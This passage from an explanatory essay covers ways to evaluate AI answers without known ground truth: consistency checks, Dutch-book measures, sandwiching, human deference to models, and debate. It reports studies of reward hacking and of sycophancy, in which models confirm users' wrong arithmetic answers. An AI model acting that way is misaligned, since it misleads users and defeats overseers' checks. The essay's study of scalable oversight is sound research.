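If the inputs satisfy P, the true answers satisfy Q. So if the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

For example, the health authority could ask the model how likely the valley is to have fewer than 20 new diagnoses in 2035, and in a separate session ask the same about fewer than 30. Any year with fewer than 20 also has fewer than 30, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. If the model answers 70 per cent to the first question and 60 per cent to the second, the authority knows, without waiting for 2035, that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

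Software testers have used this approach since the 1990s. In a 1998 technical report, Tsong Yueh Chen and two co-authors described *metamorphic testing*, which checks a program when nobody knows the correct output by running it on related inputs and comparing the results. A program that calculates sines, for instance, should give the same result for an angle x and for 180° − x. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the technique with language models. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that automates 36 of the 191 relations of this kind that its developers have collected.

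A violation proves an error only if the inputs satisfy P. If a reworded question has a slightly different meaning, its true answer may differ too. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues removed bad versions by hand after using GPT-4 to reword questions.

When two answers should be equal, the gap between them also sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose a model gives answers a and b to two versions of a question whose true answer is t, and the answers differ by d. Then

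d = |a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|

If a model's two numerical answers to the same question differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so the larger error is at least d/2. For example, if the model puts the median time from exposure to diagnosis at 22 years in one session and 28 in another, at least one answer is off by three years or more. The difference between the answers doesn't set an upper limit on either error. If the model answers 22 both times, the true median could still be 35.

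### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Chess suits this kind of test because engines play far better than people, but even a beginner can see that some positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
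- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave the rating almost unchanged, because the rating already assumes best play.
- Playing a forced move, the only legal one available, should not change the rating.
- Swapping White's and Black's positions, along with the turn to move, should not change the rating.

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.75 |
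|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0% |

A rate of 0.02 per cent is about 40 of the 200,000 boards. On each of those, at least one rating was off by more than 0.375, over a third of the distance between a draw and a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

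The rates depend heavily on which positions the evaluator tries. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated the boards for the first rule at random. Leela may be worse at such unusual positions. The rates also don't show how often Leela is wrong, since its rating of a position can satisfy all four rules and still be wrong.

Longer searches made Leela more consistent, but only gradually. With eight times as much search, the share of recommended moves that shifted the rating by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent. The share that shifted it by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent.

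Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for contradictions. It started with 1,000 random boards, kept those whose ratings changed most when rotated, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Among 50,000 boards, it found rating differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random inputs therefore doesn't rule out serious errors that a targeted search would find.

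Engines that play about equally well can also differ greatly in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. One rated positions with a neural network, while the other used rules written by human experts and searched about 50 times as many positions. Playing the recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 5.1 per cent of positions for the neural-network version and 1.6 per cent for the rule-based version.

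### Forecasts and bail decisions

To test forecasts, Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 questions about the future, most from an existing collection, and put 1,220 versions of them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
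| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A sports record never gets worse, and a running total never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are old, but their results suggest that an evaluator may need harder rules as models improve. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other model on the simple rules but only a little more consistent on the hardest one. When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, they found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule.

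They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. The instruction improved the model's performance on one test without making its forecasts more consistent in general.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People may disagree about who deserves bail, so there may be no correct decision to mark against. But most would agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect, so an evaluator can criticise a pair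 of decisions without deciding whether either one is correct. This rule is a widely shared judgement, unlike the rules for probabilities, which are mathematical.

### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

Scores from different consistency rules are hard to compare if each rule has its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) solves this by measuring every contradiction as the risk-free profit a trader could make from it.

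Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance to fewer than 20 diagnoses in 2035 and, in another session, a 60 per cent chance to 20 or more. Someone who used these probabilities as prices for bets that each return 1 if the event happens would pay 1.20 for both. Exactly one of the events will happen, so they would get back 1 and lose 0.20, whatever the number of diagnoses. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, they would lose money by selling both bets at those prices.

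A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that searching for the best Dutch book therefore tests everything the laws of probability require of a given set of answers. A model that passes will also pass any other test of coherence on the same answers.

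A trader facing fixed prices could increase the profit without limit by repeating the bets, so Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to 1. In the example, the trader puts half a unit on each bet and makes 0.10. They show that this profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, here 50 and 50 per cent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. This extends the d/2 bound to any number of related forecasts. For any consistent set, at least one of the model's probabilities differs from its counterpart by at least the trader's profit.

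Paleka and colleagues limit the profit differently, by letting prices move as the trader bets. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This gives about 0.04 for 60 and 60 per cent. It also gives more weight to contradictions near certainty. Probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent add up to 10 points more than 100 and yield a profit of 0.010. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent are also 10 points off, but yield 0.057. In the second case, one answer implies an 11 per cent chance of the opposite event and the other gives it 1 per cent, an elevenfold difference.

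Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. By that standard, o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, broke the rule about opposites on 58 per cent of questions taken from forecasting websites.

### How well consistency tracks accuracy

A consistency score would be more useful if it predicted how accurate a model's forecasts are. Paleka and colleagues tested this using ten consistency rules and a set of questions about events that happened after the models were trained, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

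Forecasters with lower total arbitrage profits tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Some of this correlation arises because better models do better on most tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency predicted forecasting performance only slightly better than MMLU did.

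The correlation between consistency and accuracy varied widely across the rules. The best rule required the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both, and its correlations were 0.92 on the first set of questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke it more tended to be somewhat more accurate. With few forecasters and ten rules, the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck, although the same rule did well on both sets of questions.

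More recently, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. The ranges overlapped in known ways, and they asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings.

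In this task, a model that just reported how often past returns had fallen in each range would be perfectly consistent and probably fairly accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy may be weaker for questions about wars or elections, where there is no such shortcut. Consistency was easy to measure precisely, and it separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, compared with 32 for accuracy.

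The results also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the inconsistency, presumably because the model could make its answers match. To test whether separate users will get compatible answers, an evaluator therefore has to ask the questions in separate sessions.

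The same method works on outcomes that nobody can check yet. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times its average for next-day returns. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually show whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested reliably handled sets of events that exclude or contain one another. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports large contradictions in a forecasting system that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. The system's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum was off by a root-mean-square average of about 22 percentage points.

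### Making forecasts consistent after the fact

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be worse, correcting the contradictions might make them better. An earlier theorem guarantees that moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent set lowers their total squared error, whatever the outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this theorem.

The guarantee applies only to the total error of the pair. Moving 60 and 60 per cent to 50 and 50 lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, but someone who cares only about the first event may be worse off. If that event happens, the squared error on its forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The correction moves both answers because it is made without information about which was better.

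Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of correction on GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the prices a profit-seeking trader would set. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan and colleagues compared several corrections to the GPT-5.1 system on questions published between May and July 2026:

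| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model, without special training, to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

The untrained model removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Accuracy improved most with the trained model, even though it left some contradictions in place. It was given the reasoning behind each forecast, so it could judge which answer had better support. Without that reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues had also trained the model on the real outcomes of earlier questions, so its success depended on ground truth as well as consistency.

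### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model that answers 50 per cent to every question obeys seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency rules, including those about opposites and reworded questions. It breaks the rule that the chance of A and B both happening equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, because it answers 0.5 for both happening and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. It also breaks the three-event version of this rule. Results on these two rules tracked accuracy best overall, perhaps because a forecaster can't satisfy them just by answering near 50 per cent.

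Harder rules don't help against a systematic error. Suppose a model has learned that miners in the valley breathed half as much dust as they really did. It may calculate every forecast correctly from that figure. Its chances of fewer than 20 and fewer than 30 diagnoses would then be consistent with each other, but all its forecasts would be too optimistic. No trader could make a risk-free profit from them, because they fit a possible world. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

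Extreme confidence can make real models look consistent too. Dragonevskiy found almost no contradictions among Qwen2.5-7B's answers within a single question format, but this small model was also nearly certain about almost everything. SmolLM3-3B was much less sure about fictional subjects than about real ones, as a well-informed model should be. A consistency score alone wouldn't show this difference, so an evaluator should also check how confident the answers are and include questions the model has no basis for answering.

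Dragonevskiy learned more by comparing answers across two formats as well as to opposite statements. The median profit for Qwen2.5-7B was zero on capital cities but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. Such a test can help find subjects on which a model's answers are unreliable, though it can't supply the right answers. It would still miss a model that repeats one invented figure about the village's history in every format.

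### Training on consistency

Consistency checks are attractive for training because developers can generate unlimited numbers of them without paying anyone for answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on relations between answers as well as on single answers. They warn that a model could satisfy these relations with useless answers, for instance by becoming too cautious to ever contradict itself, and they recommend also rewarding the model for correct or helpful answers.

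Dragonevskiy's experiments show how the training can go wrong. He trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts and added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its answers. The median profit on opposite statements fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of four runs the model's accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some of its answers had become 50 per cent whatever the statement, and others had become extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth, so these failed models would still have scored very well on a check for contradictions.

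Adding a second penalty, for wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known, largely fixed this. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for models trained without either penalty. But the second penalty requires known answers, so it can't directly prevent the problem on subjects where nobody knows the answers.

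Another form of consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers across repeated attempts or differently worded prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven such methods to models they had trained to behave badly. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task, but they reduced sycophancy, or agreeing with users' mistakes, in only a quarter of 174 runs. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems in much the same way each time, so rewarding consistency tended to make them more sycophantic. The effect was large in base versions of Llama and close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the models people use.

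Consistency can still help as one part of a training signal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels data without human answers by searching for labels that the model can predict from one another. The method also requires the labels to be logically consistent. Without that requirement, the search nearly always ended in a useless solution on one dataset, while the results on another were only moderately worse.

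Once developers have trained a model on a set of consistency rules, its score on those rules is poor evidence of accuracy, because the training may have removed the contradictions and left the errors. The score is better evidence if the model became consistent without training on the rules. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports such a case from 2025. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast outcomes cut its arbitrage violations by 15 per cent overall, although the model became less consistent on opposites. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary keep inventing checks that the model is likely to fail. An evaluator could also keep some rules secret from developers and test only the finished model on them.

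## Testing oversight methods on questions whose answers are withheld

A consistency check can show that a model is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether to believe an answer that passes. Researchers can test a method for deciding this on questions with known answers, as long as the people using the method don't see the correct answers until they have finished.

### How sandwiching works

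In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design of this kind called *sandwiching*. The name refers to the model's knowledge of a subject, which falls between that of two groups of people.

Suppose the health authority wants to know whether its office staff could judge a model's claims about dust disease. The staff question the model however they like, then accept or reject each of 200 claims. They may not ask a lung specialist or read anything the specialists have written. The specialists mark the same claims separately, and the staff don't see those verdicts until the end. The staff must also decide for themselves when their method is good enough, because in real use nobody would tell them. In Cotra's full version, the staff would then train the model, and the specialists would compare it with a model trained on the specialists' own feedback.

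To measure success, researchers compare the accuracy of the staff alone, the model alone, the staff with the model, and the specialists. Suppose the staff alone are right on 55 per cent of claims, the model on 75 per cent and the specialists on 95 per cent. If the staff score 75 per cent with the model, they may have copied its answers. If they score 90 per cent, they have closed three quarters of the gap between the model and the specialists.

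The experiment tests the staff's method, not the 200 claims, and the authority can only hope that the method also works on claims that no specialist can mark. Anthropic therefore sets a demanding goal for such research, which is to find a method that succeeds on the first attempt, without expert feedback, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

### A first trial with exam questions and short stories

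Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with a model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. One group answered MMLU questions, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY test. The stories were about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

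The five people in each group answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained to act as a helpful assistant.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
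| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points or more above both people working alone and the model alone. Participants said they had learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the story task, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

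The trial was small, and it departed from the design by showing participants the correct answer after every question. This made the task easier because they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves, which suggests that the feedback helped little. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher than the rest without the model (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY). Sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but these exclusions also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

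The participants were also too sure of their answers. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently and they didn't know enough to object.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

A pair can beat both of its members without anyone checking anything. Suppose a person is certain of the answer to 40 per cent of questions, and is right about all of them. The model is right on 75 per cent of questions of every kind. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the pair's accuracy is

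0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 75% = 85%

This is 10 points better than the model alone, but the person caught no errors outside their own knowledge, and a quarter of the answers they copied are wrong.

Now suppose a better model is right on 98 per cent of questions, and the person is right on 95 per cent of the questions they feel sure of. The same strategy gives

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 98% = 96.8%

The pair now does worse than the model alone. In general, suppose a person feels sure of a share k of the questions and is right on a share c of those, while the model is right on a share m of both those questions and the rest. The pair then gains k(c − m) over the model. The gain is negative when the model is more accurate than the person is on the questions the person feels sure of. When the person knows nothing about a question, the strategy is simply to trust the model.

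Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected that this strategy explained part of Anthropic's result, and reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that on MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared when Anthropic repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

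People probably ask the model more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Cross-examining the model could therefore have contributed to the gains even though longer conversations did not do better.

A rough calculation supports the deference explanation better than the message counts do. Someone who knows the answers to 43 per cent of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57 per cent, as the participants did alone. If that person copies a model that is right 57.2 per cent of the time instead of guessing, the score rises to about 75.6 per cent, close to the participants' 75.4. The close match is partly luck, since real people also have hunches and partial memories, but it shows that deference alone could have produced the whole gain on MMLU.

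This explanation accounts less easily for the QuALITY result. The same calculation predicts 72 per cent, but participants scored 76.8 per cent. They had no earlier knowledge of the stories, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result. Checking a quotation against a text also provides independent evidence, because the text doesn't come from the model.

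### When the model is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and asked each person four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a first answer, talked to the model, and answered again. Their instructions included the questioning strategies that Anthropic's participants had recommended.

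Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent after it. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by copying its original answers.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong. They answered 72 of these questions correctly, or 37.5 per cent. Given their overall score, they must have correctly answered about 82 per cent of the questions the model got right. They therefore gained about 9 percentage points by disagreeing with the model's wrong answers and lost about 13 by disagreeing with its right ones.

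This trade-off becomes harsher as models improve. If a model is right on a share m of questions, and an overseer corrects a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share w of its right ones, the overseer improves on the model only if

(1 − m) × r > m × w

To improve on a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, an overseer has to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 49. With that model, an overseer who wrongly rejected one right answer in 50 would have to correct 98 per cent of the errors to break even.

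Good judgement accounts for only part of the 72 successes. In 20 of them the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, and in four the participant seems to have picked the right option by mistake. Recchia and colleagues credited 40 to participants who had drawn a contradiction out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies. Participants would have no contradiction to find if the model held a consistent false belief.

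Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73 per cent, and the other group scored 69 per cent. The difference in how much the two groups improved could be due to chance, but those who read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The participants were online workers who spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources, so a longer study with web access was the natural next step.

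### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the two branches of law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (the actual figure was 75 per cent), and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

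The people with the list got 73 per cent right and those without it got 74 per cent. Specialists thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested searches were likely to help, so the result is weak evidence of what better guidance might do. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the other 106 people, and the worst two scored 50 and 58. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have moved people's accuracy closer to GPT-4's own, raising low scores and lowering high ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

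Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms three of them may feel surer of the conclusion even if a fourth statement contains the error. Another possible explanation is that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the easiest web pages to find are misleading, in which case an unbiased reader could also have reached the wrong conclusion. Either way, a health official who feels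 reassured after looking up a model's claim has weaker evidence for it than they think.

### Debate and its baseline

If people tend to look for support for a claim, one remedy is to have someone else look for its flaws. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed points. The proposal works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

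Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50 per cent, which makes the baseline easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. A judge who always believes a model that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 75 per cent, and debate has to do better than that to be worth using. Recchia and colleagues' participants were in effect judging open consultancies.

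In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate did better in studies by Julian Michael and co-authors (2023) and Akbir Khan and co-authors (2024), where the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan's group also found that stronger consultants misled judges more often, whereas more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

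A judge who can't see the story may benefit from debate simply because the debaters quote from it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and co-authors removed this advantage and tested models on mathematics, code and logic. Debate was less useful on these tasks and did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly.

### A trial without a convincing liar

In 2024, a group at New York University tested judges who lacked expertise, instead of hiding a text from them. Five people who couldn't program judged questions about code. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output the function would produce. In some cases two models argued for different outputs, and in others one model argued for a randomly chosen output. The judges could also use a search engine.

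The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then abandoned the design. On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for a wrong output. On harder ones, Claude 3 Opus made obvious mistakes whichever side it was on, and it refused to help if its instructions hinted at deception. The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting less than one website per question on average.

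The judges were often right even when a single model argued for the wrong output, so the experiment couldn't test debate. Debate is meant to protect judges from persuasive falsehoods, and an experiment can show whether it does only if the judges would otherwise believe them. The group therefore didn't count the result against debate, and hoped that others could train a model to argue more persuasively for wrong outputs.

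### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let each model argue for its own view, so none had to lie. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had a proposer but no critic.

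The problems were 976 programming tasks, which could be checked by running tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent.

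The table also shows how often the judge worked through the question itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of only summarising what the other models had written.

| Task | Arguing model | Judge | Change from adding a critic | Judge did its own working, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
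| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% and 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% and 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic gave the judges something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first pairing's gain shrank from 14 to 7.3 points, which was still too large to be chance.

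Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just accepting them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could also explain the results. In all five, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone doesn't predict whether debate will work.

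Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant worked less well than debate, which suggests that the benefit came from independent criticism rather than extra computation.

An evaluator who wants to apply this result to a claim about dust disease must first find out whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting false medical claims. That requires a set of medical claims with known answers, and any advantage the critic shows on them may not carry over to claims whose answers are unknown.

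### People improved, and model judges were mixed

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic aircraft, and someone who thinks they never existed is likely to accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

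Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Across five experiments, the researchers collected 507 human judgements, in roughly equal numbers from people who began with a true belief about the general topic and people who began with a false one.

In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

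The increase after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If reading the debate had only led them to choose at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 of the 16 points. The consultancy group started near 50 per cent, so choosing at random would have raised its accuracy little. After the arguments, the debate group was 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct mistaken people than that it works better than consultancy.

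Confidence helped predict accuracy here, unlike in the web research experiment. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with people who went on to discuss the question in groups. After the debate, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with at least 75 per cent confidence. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it.

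The results for model judges were more varied than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3 to 78.9 may be chance, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fall from 72.3 to 47.5 is not. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little. Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little but could still mislead them. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4. A model may keep to such a belief because it was instructed to, so this is a poor imitation of a person who is sincerely mistaken.

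The two studies of 2026 seem to disagree about model judges, but they set the judges different tasks:

| | Elasky and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether a solution is correct | Which of two statements is true |
| Who chooses the sides | The models, and the critic may agree | The researchers |
| How the judge could check | By working through the problem | Only from memory |
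| Judges | Models | People and models |
| Main comparison | Open consultancy on the same problems | The judge's own answer before the debate |

In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic's decision to disagree is evidence because it was free to agree. In an assigned debate, one model always argues for the false statement, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that there is an objection and has to weigh its content. A judge can test an objection about code by tracing through the program, but it can't work out American aviation policy by reasoning alone. The valley's health authority would face both kinds of question. A critic might well help it with an error in the report's calculations but be less help with an obscure date.

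### From known answers to unknown ones

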